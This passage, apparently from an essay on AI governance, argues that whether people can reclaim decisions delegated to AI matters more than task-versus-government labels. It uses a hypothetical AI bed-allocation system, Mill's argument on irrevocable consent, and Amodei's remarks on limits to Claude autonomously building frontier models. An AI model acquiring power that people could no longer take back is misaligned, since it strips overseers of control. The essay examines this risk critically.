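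Suppose a health ministry lets an AI system decide which patients get hospital beds. The minister can legally overrule it, but will rarely dare to if the hospitals have dismissed everyone who used to do the job and no official can follow the system's reasoning. Allocating beds is a task in Amodei's sense, yet the public has lost much of its control over it.

Whether people could reclaim a decision they have delegated may therefore matter more than whether it counts as a task or as government. Many legislatures let a central bank set interest rates but can withdraw that power by passing a law. It is more doubtful that people can validly consent to a transfer of power that nobody could reverse. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people cannot legitimately sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all future freedom. A majority that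 gave an AI system irrevocable power would be giving up its own future freedom and that of the minority and everyone born later.

This question is most urgent in AI research. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another fully on its own, and he accepts that there may need to be limits. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not say where those limits should be.
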